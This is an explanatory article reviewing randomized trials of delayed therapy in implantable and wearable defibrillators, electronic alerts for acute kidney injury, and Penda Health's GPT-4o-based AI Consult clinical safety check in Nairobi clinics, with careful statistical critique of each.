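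ADVANCE III, a randomized trial of 1,902 patients, compared defibrillators that treated after 30 fast beats out of 40 with defibrillators that treated after 18 out of 24 (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013, *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*). At 188 beats a minute, the slowest rate the devices treated, the 12 extra beats take about four seconds.

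Waiting a few seconds longer reduced treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years (rate ratio 0.63, 0.51 to 0.78) and roughly halved the rate of first inappropriate shocks. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) reports that hospital stays fell from 51.7 to 42.1 per 100 patient-years. Deaths barely differed, at 5.5 against 6.3 per 100 patient-years.

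Fainting caused by arrhythmia was more common with the longer wait (3.1 versus 1.9 per 100 patient-years). De Sensi and colleagues describe this as no increase because the difference was not statistically significant, but the interval for the rate ratio (0.76 to 3.41) includes everything from a small decrease to more than a tripling. If the observed difference is real, the longer wait led to about 21 fewer treatments, nine of them shocks, for each additional faint. Many patients would probably accept that trade-off, though someone who drives for a living might not.

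### Rhythms that end on their own

In MADIT-RIT, appropriate therapy (treatment for the rhythms the devices are meant to stop) fell almost as sharply as inappropriate therapy. The usual explanation is that many of these rhythms stopped before the longer wait was over.

The high-rate arm alone cannot establish this, because its devices never treated rhythms of 170 to 199 beats a minute, however long they lasted, which made a drop in treatment inevitable. Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*, made a fairer comparison by looking only at rhythms of 200 or more, which all three arms treated, but after different delays.

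| | Delay before treatment | Patients treated | Patients whose final treatment was pacing | Patients whose final treatment was a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | 3.4 seconds | 11.5% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| **High-rate** | 4.9 seconds | 6.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| **Delayed** | 14.4 seconds | 4.7% | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Moss and colleagues assigned patients at random, so dangerous rhythms should have started about equally often in each arm. Yet waiting 11 seconds longer cut the number of patients treated by more than half. If early pacing had been preventing shocks in those patients, shocks should have been more common in the delayed arm, but they were not. Fainting and deaths did not increase either, though they would have if the untreated rhythms had usually continued and done harm.

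The inference is therefore a good one for most of these rhythms. It is weaker for a small minority, because only about 16 to 19 patients in each arm received a shock, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, randomizing the waiting time shows roughly how many interventions were false, even though nobody can tell which ones.

Early treatment also makes pacing look more effective than it is. In the 2004 trial PainFREE Rx II, pacing ended 72% of fast ventricular tachycardias, after statistical adjustment. In the more recent APPRAISE ATP trial, whose devices waited longer, it ended only 54%. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) attributes the difference to the earlier trial treating rhythms that would have stopped anyway. Any overseer that acts quickly can look more effective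 in the same way, because its recovery rate includes cases that would have recovered without it.

### Why fewer patients died

Researchers still disagree about what caused the drop in deaths in MADIT-RIT. One explanation is that shocks injure the heart. In *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found that the risk of death was 6.3 times as high after an appropriate shock and 2.6 times as high after inappropriate therapy, whether a shock or pacing.

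But patients who receive shocks tend to be sicker already. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients in which inappropriate shocks were followed by more deaths when atrial fibrillation caused them, but not when a faulty wire did. If the shocks themselves were causing the deaths, deaths should have risen in both groups. The groups in MADIT-RIT also differed much more in pacing than in shocks.

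The pacing may therefore have been harmful. Ruwald and colleagues found no added risk in patients who received only appropriate pacing (hazard ratio 1.02), but the confidence interval was wide (0.36 to 2.88). APPRAISE ATP is a better test because its researchers randomly assigned 2,595 patients to devices that paced once before shocking or to devices that only shocked. Pacing delayed the first shock but did not significantly reduce the total number of shocks. It sped up the rhythm in 3.7% of the episodes it treated, and clusters of repeated arrhythmias were about twice as common in the pacing group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.15 (0.94 to 1.41), which is compatible with some harm but not with a doubling of the death rate. Conventional devices in MADIT-RIT paced sooner and more often, so APPRAISE ATP does not completely settle whether their pacing was harmful.

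Chance probably explains part of the drop in deaths. In the main analysis, patients with conventional programming had 2.2 times the risk of death of those with high-rate programming, and the ratio was still 2.0 after Ruwald and colleagues adjusted for the treatments each patient had received. If those treatments had caused the extra deaths, the adjustment should have brought the ratio much closer to 1. ADVANCE III found no clear difference in deaths, which also suggests that the true benefit is smaller than the one MADIT-RIT found, although ADVANCE III tested a shorter delay. There is a good case for waiting longer even if it saves no lives, because it spares patients many treatments and there is little sign that it increases deaths.

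### Changing devices already in use

Most people with an ICD in 2012 had the old settings. Martini and colleagues cite a registry in which doctors reprogrammed 64% of older devices within 20 months of MADIT-RIT's publication, but gave only 2% the trial's high-rate or delayed settings. Many doctors may have seen no reason to change a device that had not yet misfired.

At their own hospitals, Martini and colleagues set 193 patients' defibrillators to higher rate limits and longer delays. None of these patients received inappropriate therapy, compared with 2.4% of 254 earlier patients, and none fainted, compared with 2.8%. Deaths were similar in the two groups. This is modest evidence that the trial results apply to older devices, because the 2.4% is only six people, nearly all the patients were men, and the groups came from different years.

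The problem persists in newer implants. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found that 69% of 1,815 European primary-prevention devices implanted from 2018 to 2022 did not have the recommended restrictive settings.

### When waiting kills

Bruce Wilkoff, the cardiologist who led PREPARE, wrote an editorial accompanying MADIT-RIT. He advised doctors to wait for certainty and accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, as Stuart reported in *AHA*. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) described ten patients whose working devices failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed a shock from outside the body, and the device eventually rescued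 one.

One of those who died was a 66-year-old man whose device treated only rhythms above 190 beats a minute. His tachycardia began at about 155, too slow for the device to treat, and then turned into fibrillation. The device detected the fibrillation after 13 seconds and began charging. Nine seconds later it missed some of the weak, irregular signals, classified the rhythm as normal and canceled the shock. Paramedics arrived too late to prevent fatal brain damage. Thøgersen and colleagues concluded that a limit of 180, which a trial had tested in that manufacturer's devices, would have led to a shock.

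Waiting is therefore dangerous when a rhythm is already stopping blood flow, when a slower rhythm can deteriorate without crossing the limit, or when the signal becomes harder to read as the patient gets worse. In this man, more observation reduced certainty, contrary to the assumption behind the formal tests for deciding when to stop watching.

In seven of the ten cases, doctors had set a rate limit that met general guidelines but had not been tested in any published trial of that manufacturer's devices. Each trial of longer waiting had used one company's devices, and different companies' devices count beats and filter signals differently. The risk for a typical patient cannot be estimated from a case series of failures, but untreated fibrillation despite recommended settings accounted for 11% of all deaths during the study period.

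The longer wait also needs to be tested separately in patients who have already survived a dangerous rhythm, because they are more likely to have another. MADIT-RIT excluded these patients. ADVANCE III included 477 of them, and the longer wait reduced their treatments by a quarter, but the group was too small to rule out a small increase in deaths.

Deaths caused by waiting to give a shock are easy to overlook, because when a patient with a failing heart dies suddenly, the disease seems to be the cause. Monkhouse and colleagues, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, report that hospitals rarely check a device after the patient dies. Their London clinic had found no missed arrhythmias among 849 patients, but later identified six people who had died without the shocks they needed, using data downloaded incidentally after death. Trials that count deaths from every cause avoid this problem if they are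 large enough.

### Wearable defibrillators

A wearable defibrillator is an external device that patients use for weeks or months while doctors decide whether they need an implant. It cannot pace the heart. When it detects a dangerous rhythm that persists, it gives a shock unless the patient presses a button to stop it.

De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 wearers in which 22 patients stopped 47 shocks by pressing a button. Recordings showed that 24 of those episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, more than the 13 episodes that the device appropriately shocked. Pressing the button proves that the patient is still conscious, which heart rate alone cannot show, but the rhythm might still have become dangerous.

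Even a necessary shock may not save the patient. In the VEST trial, 20 of the 1,524 people assigned a wearable defibrillator after a heart attack received appropriate shocks. The shocks initially restored a normal rhythm in all 20, but six died within 90 days. In an earlier trial of implanted defibrillators in 674 patients with recent heart attacks, 12 patients with the device and 29 without it died from arrhythmia. Total deaths were almost identical, however, because more of the patients with implants died of other causes.

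De Sensi and colleagues accept that wearable defibrillators reliably stop dangerous heart rhythms. They mainly criticize the use of these devices for primary prevention, which has spread faster than the evidence. They cite an analysis in which the device cost about $42,000 per year of healthy life gained if patients had a 4% risk of cardiac arrest over three months, but more than $200,000 if the risk was 0.5%.

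## Hospital alerts for kidney injury

A defibrillator treats the patient directly, but many overseers can only warn someone else. For example, some hospital software detects acute kidney injury and alerts the patient's clinicians. Its alerts are nearly always correct, so trials of the software test whether a correct warning helps.

### The blood test and the alert

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and usually causes no symptoms, so clinicians often miss it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) link it to a nearly tenfold increase in the risk of dying in hospital, although some of that increase reflects the illnesses that damage the kidneys.

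The standard test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Under an international rule, a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past seven days. A doubling counts as stage 2 and a tripling as stage 3.

The alert software applies the same rule that defines kidney injury, so it is wrong mainly when the laboratory results are wrong. Of the 6,030 patients in Wilson and colleagues' trial, only 11 turned out never to have had kidney injury.

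But many of the correctly diagnosed cases would have gone well if left alone, like the heart rhythms that stop by themselves. About 78% of these patients never got past stage 1, and in 72% the injury lasted less than two days.

### The 2021 trial

Wilson and colleagues ran their trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. When a clinician opened the record of a patient who met the rule, the software randomly assigned that patient to the alert or to usual care. For 3,059 patients, the software showed a pop-up about the kidney injury, with an option to add it to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans. The pop-up included no treatment recommendations. For the other 2,971 patients, the software logged the alert without showing it.

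Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had worsened by at least one stage of kidney injury, received dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13). The interval is consistent with a relative reduction of about 7% at most. Before the trial, the researchers decided that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians.

The alert changed what clinicians did, but not by much. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% of those without it, and urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%. The largest change was in how often they recorded the diagnosis, which they did for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% of those without it. They consulted a kidney specialist for 24% of patients in both groups.

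### More deaths in two hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without it (relative risk 1.82, 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with the alert (relative risk 0.89, 0.74 to 1.06).

Wilson and colleagues suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded some patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the result. Neither did accounting for drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts, which might have caused alert fatigue. They could not test the remaining explanations. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to give unnecessary treatment for fear of a lawsuit. Larger teaching hospitals may also have safeguards against mistakes,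 such as wrong drug doses, that smaller hospitals lack.

Three findings support taking the harm seriously. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (*P* = 0.003), and adjusting for how sick the patients were only reduced the relative risk to 1.58. The death rate without the alert also matched the two hospitals' rate before the trial, so it was not unusually low.

However, the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be grouped in many ways, and some groupings will show a large difference by chance. The harm also seems too large to be explained by the known changes in care. Across the whole trial, the alert led to about four more fluid drips per 100 patients, while these two hospitals had seven more deaths per 100. Chance probably explains much of the gap, but a smaller real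 harm is possible. The team later wanted to test a different alert at the same two hospitals, but the ethics board refused, so that trial could not show whether the harm was real.

### When clinicians respond and patients do no better

In an earlier trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2015, software at a Philadelphia hospital paged the responsible clinician and the ward pharmacist within an hour of detecting kidney injury. Within a week, 7.2% of the 1,201 patients with the alert had received dialysis, compared with 5.9% of the 1,192 without it, and 5.9% had died, compared with 5.1%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Overall, the alerts did not lead clinicians to consult specialists more often or prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys. On surgical wards, clinicians did consult specialists more often for patients with the alert, and may also have used more dialysis.

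*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review, describes a later analysis of the same data that identified older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine as most likely to benefit. This is only a lead for future research, because the analysis searched for subgroups in a trial that found no overall benefit.

A trial in Nanjing, China, weakens one possible explanation for these two trials' results, that clinicians did too little in response to the alerts. In that trial, reported in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), clinicians received text messages with the creatinine result and general advice, such as stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys. The alerts changed care a great deal, but patients did no better.

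| | Alert (1,123 patients) | Usual care (1,085) |
|---|---|---|
| **New intravenous fluids within two days** | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| **Repeat creatinine test within two days** | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| **Urine test within two days** | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| **Took anti-inflammatory painkillers within three days** | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| **Kidney injury got worse in hospital** | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| **Dialysis in hospital** | 18.8% | 15.9% |
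| **Died within 28 days** | 35.6% | 34.0% |

The differences in care are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in outcomes could be. The trial's one notable weakness is that Li and colleagues dropped more than half of the 4,536 randomized patients from the analysis, because the software could not screen out everyone who was ineligible. The remaining groups were still similar at the start. Most likely, the extra tests and fluids did little for the average patient, or helped some and harmed others.

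Randomized trials show a similar result when combined. *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes* (Altobaishat, Abouzid and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten trials with 18,355 patients. Some were small, such as the 875-patient pilot *Value of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury in high-risk wards* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The pooled relative risk of death with alerts was 1.00 (0.93 to 1.07), and dialysis was, if anything, more common (relative risk 1.11, 0.99 to 1.24). One favorable result, fewer cases of high potassium, is based on only 18 cases.

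### Why before-and-after studies looked better

Li and colleagues counted ten non-randomized studies of kidney injury alerts, and seven reported better outcomes. The largest before-and-after study that Wilson and colleagues discuss included 64,512 patients, and mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after the alert system was introduced.

Alerts can lower a hospital's recorded death rate for kidney injury without preventing any deaths, because they can change which patients the hospital counts. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have kidney injury and 100 of them die. Before the alert, clinicians diagnose 500 of the 1,000, mostly the sicker ones, and 75 of those die, a death rate of 15%. With the alert, they diagnose 800, and 90 of those die, a rate of about 11%. The recorded death rate falls by a quarter, even though the same 100 patients die.

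More testing can have the same effect by finding mild cases. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a Brazilian before-and-after study, found that mortality fell after the alert. But more patients also stayed at stage 1, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the fall. Randomized trials of individual patients avoid this problem because the software identifies all patients by the same rule before randomly selecting whose clinicians see the alert.

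Other changes over time can also make an alert look effective. In the study of 64,512 patients, mortality did not change among patients without kidney injury, so a general improvement in hospital care probably doesn't explain the drop among patients with it. But better kidney care or a milder mix of cases could still explain the drop.

Hospitals often introduce an alert with staff training and a care bundle, a standard set of checks and treatments. One British trial introduced all three at five hospitals in random order, covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients had shorter stays, but mortality did not change.

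Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies, six of them randomized, with 41,837 patients in total. They found no clear difference in deaths with alerts (relative risk 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03), but more dialysis (1.16, 1.05 to 1.28). Kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts (0.91, 0.84 to 0.99), but only five studies measured this, and none of the three randomized ones found a clear reduction. Dialysis may have risen because more patients saw specialists, who started it earlier. If so, some of it may have been unnecessary.

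Randomized trials can instead understate an alert's benefit, because the same clinicians often treat patients in both groups and might use what they learn from the alerts to improve everyone's care. Wilson and colleagues checked for this in 2021 and found no sign that the alert's effect faded over time. In Nanjing, the two groups received such different care that clinicians can't have been applying the advice equally to both.

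### Alerts that name a drug to stop

Wilson explained the disappointing results in a lecture summarized in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025). An alert cannot work if clinicians already know about the problem, don't care about it, or have no specific action to take, or if the action makes no difference to the patient.

In the team's next trial, the alerts suggested a specific action. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury at four teaching hospitals. All were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, blood-pressure drugs that act on the renin–angiotensin hormone system, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert named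 the drug, asked clinicians to consider whether the patient needed it, and linked to the screen where they could stop it.

Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. Kidney injury got worse, or the patient had dialysis or died, in 23.1% of cases with the alert and 25.3% without it (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01). This is more encouraging than the 2021 result because it is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, although it is also compatible with no benefit.

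| | Patients | Drug stopped, with alert | Drug stopped, without alert | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-inflammatory painkillers** | 1,553 | 82% | 79% | No clear difference |
| **Blood-pressure drugs** | 2,679 | 71% | 62% | No clear difference |
| **Proton pump inhibitors** | 3,298 | 22% | 17% | 27% with alert, 31% without |

Guidelines firmly advise stopping the painkillers, and most clinicians did so without an alert, so the alert made little difference. It had more effect on whether clinicians stopped the blood-pressure drugs, but stopping those may do as much harm as good. These drugs lower the pressure that drives filtration in the kidneys, but they may also improve the kidneys' blood supply.

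Only patients taking proton pump inhibitors appeared to benefit from the alert (relative risk 0.88, 0.79 to 0.98), and stopping the drug probably does not explain most of that benefit. The alert led about five more patients per 100 to stop the drug and was followed by about four fewer bad outcomes per 100. To explain that difference, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in nearly every additional patient who stopped. Wilson and colleagues estimated that it accounted for only 11% of the benefit, though with a wide margin of error (3% to 45%). The alert may have improved these patients' care in other ways, or the result may be due to chance, since these patients were one of three subgroups in a trial with no clear overall effect.

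The ethics board restricted how strongly the alert could recommend stopping a drug, which may have limited its effect. Wilson and colleagues also point to NINJA, a program that reduced kidney injury in hospitalized children by targeting harmful drugs, but NINJA was not a randomized trial.

### Personal advice and earlier warnings

Kidney injury has many causes, so the same advice may not suit every patient. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), Aklilu, Menez and colleagues had a doctor and a pharmacist write individual recommendations for 4,003 patients within an hour of detection. A computer then randomly assigned each patient's recommendations to be delivered or withheld.

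This design shows how much of the advice clinicians would have carried out without receiving it. They carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations and 24.3% of the undelivered ones. Each patient had between three and four recommendations, so delivering them produced roughly one additional action for every three patients. Kidney injury got worse, or the patient had dialysis or died, in 19.8% of cases with the advice and 18.4% without it (difference 1.4 percentage points, −1.1 to 3.8). In Newswise's *Yale study explores kidney team impact on acute injury care*, Aklilu suggested focusing on particular kinds of kidney injury or particular hospital units.

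Warnings may also come too late, since creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chicago trial that used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk before their creatinine rose. Half were assigned to see a kidney specialist within six hours. Of these, 42% developed kidney injury, compared with 36% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large benefit. Clinicians also fully followed only 41% of the early advice on drugs, fluids and blood pressure, perhaps because it seemed less urgent while the kidneys still appeared healthy.

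In MEnD-AKI, a larger trial at eight hospitals, pharmacists reviewed an AI system's predictions and phoned physicians with advice. *What MEnD-AKI Revealed About AI Alerts* (Kane-Gill, 2026) reports that more than half of the alerts gave the pharmacists nothing to act on, and only 12% of high-priority recommendations reached physicians by phone. The pharmacists' involvement did not significantly reduce serious kidney problems compared with a passive alert.

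Even a simple, specific request may not change care. *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening* (Créon, 2026) reports that alerts about missing tests for chronic kidney disease, a related long-term condition, did not improve screening or later care in 65 Stockholm primary care centers.

The most promising result comes from a trial of treatment, BigpAK-2, described by Churpek and colleagues. In it, 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests showed a high risk of kidney injury were assigned to either usual care or a care bundle that included avoiding harmful drugs and closely monitoring circulation. Moderate or severe kidney injury developed in 14.4% of patients assigned to the bundle and 22.3% of those assigned to usual care. Staff delivered the full bundle to 47% of the first group and 5% of the second, a much larger difference in care than most of the alerts produced.

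### When a correct warning is not worth giving

There is strong evidence that alerting clinicians to kidney injury without saying what to do does not help the average hospital patient. Alerts that name a remedy make clinicians more likely to act, but so far they have not clearly improved outcomes. Such an alert can help only if the remedy works and staff carry it out for patients who would not otherwise have received it.

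The threshold formula gives the same answer, because the threshold rises toward 100% as an intervention becomes less effective. An alert that has any downside and prevents no harm isn't justified even when the diagnosis is certain. The 2021 trial generated 226,316 alerts, including the hidden ones, or about 38 per patient, so even a few seconds of attention for each would add up. A hospital would probably do better to use that time to deliver the BigpAK-2 bundle to high-risk surgical patients.

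## An AI safety check for clinicians in Kenya

The kidney alerts apply one rule to one condition. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check for mistakes of any kind while the clinician is still seeing the patient. The tool, called AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

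### From advice on request to automatic checks

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record and chose the kind they wanted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was used in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, 46.8%, based on logs from July to September 2024, when use was still rising.

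Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, interviewed Penda's staff and found that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. They warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to ask for.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician moves on from a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

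| Color | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | No concerns | A checkmark |
| **Yellow** | Moderate concerns | A bell icon, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| **Red** | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the decision or leave it as it is.

Penda's three colors let it set a separate threshold for each kind of interruption. A bell icon barely interrupts the clinician, so a weak suspicion can justify it. A pop-up stops the clinician's work, so Penda reserves it for cases where harm is likely or would be severe. Yellow alerts can still help clinicians find serious problems. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged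 the boy's fast heart rate, the officer listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

### Setting the thresholds

Penda's clinical team set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples of each color into the model's instructions, watching how clinicians reacted, and revising the instructions. The team did not calculate the thresholds from probabilities and consequences.

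Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, which fired too often. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the missing details were reasonable to ask about. But recording all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In terms of the threshold formula, Penda had underestimated the burden of acting on these alerts.

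Clinicians got some red alerts for omitting things they could not be expected to provide. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda removed many such alerts during the first month of use, but not all. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

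Testing also revealed a loop. A red alert about an earlier field could appear while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes. The software treated acknowledging the alert as leaving the notes, so it sent the unfinished notes for checking. The model found them incomplete and returned another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgments from triggering checks.

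### When to run the check

If a check runs too early, it flags missing information that the clinician is about to enter, but if it runs too late, the decision is already hard to reverse. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Checking after each field is filled in catches the mistake before that conversation.

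The tool works only if it responds quickly. When many clinicians began using it at once, responses slowed until the advice came too late to use, and engineers had to rebuild part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length before answering. The green checkmark is also meant to save time, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

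Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, which made the check too late. No software setting could fix this, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

### The 2025 study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model logged its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues analyzed 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits and scored each part of the care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

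During the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement to act on the alerts. From March, Penda assigned respected colleagues to coach them, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

| | Fewer errors with the tool, first month | Fewer errors with the tool, from March |
|---|---|---|
| **History** | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
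| **Tests** | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| **Diagnosis** | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| **Treatment** | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The improvement in diagnosis and treatment became clear only after coaching began. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red result unresolved. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda also made the software more reliable during this time, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

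Treatment errors remained common even with the tool. The published figures imply that reviewers found them in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. Reviewers found an error 68% of the time when the model's final verdict on the treatment was red and 34% of the time when it was green. The colors were therefore informative, but treatments marked green still often contained errors.

Over the study, the share of visits with at least one red field at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that passed the model's check. Their notes grew longer, and when OpenAI's models scored the visits in place of the physicians, the models' scores mostly showed larger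 improvements than the physicians' scores had.

The physicians' scores have a similar weakness because they were also based on the notes. A clinician who asked all the right questions but wrote down few of the answers would score badly. Reviewers who scored the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician reviewers, helped analyze and report the results, and advised Penda on developing the tool. Several of its employees were coauthors. Random assignment and blinded reviewers limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results, but the company had a commercial interest in favorable ones.

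The tool also took up clinicians' time, with the median visit lasting 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Penda's safety reports included two deaths that reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model had repeatedly recommended checking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. But this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendations.

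### The randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

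The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

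Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The researchers randomized officers rather than patients, and the groups were often unbalanced at individual clinics. The Pipeline clinic, for example, had 90 patients with the tool and 585 without it, while Kawangware had 329 with it and 24 without. The following invented numbers show how this imbalance could produce a result like the trial's.

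| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 24 of 800 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| **Both clinics together** | 27 of 1,200 (2.25%) | 24 of 1,200 (2%) |

At each clinic, the tool cuts failures by a quarter. It looks harmful overall only because two-thirds of the patients treated with it were at the clinic with sicker patients. Differences between officers can have the same effect. The trial had 196 failures across 103 officers, so a few officers with unusually difficult cases could change the totals.

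The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average across clinics.

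### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). It is unclear whether their decisions really were better and, if so, why their patients did not clearly benefit.

The trial may have been too small. Its designers planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In the earlier study, treatment and diagnostic errors fell by 13–16%. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop only from 2% to about 1.7%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement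 in care prevents few failures.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool, since many of the same officers had probably taken part in the rollout and some may have kept the habits they learned. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study found clear improvements in diagnosis and treatment only after Penda had pressed clinicians to respond.

Patients' behavior is also an unreliable measure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be disappointed to leave without an antibiotic they did not need, so more of them could go to another clinic if prescribing improves.

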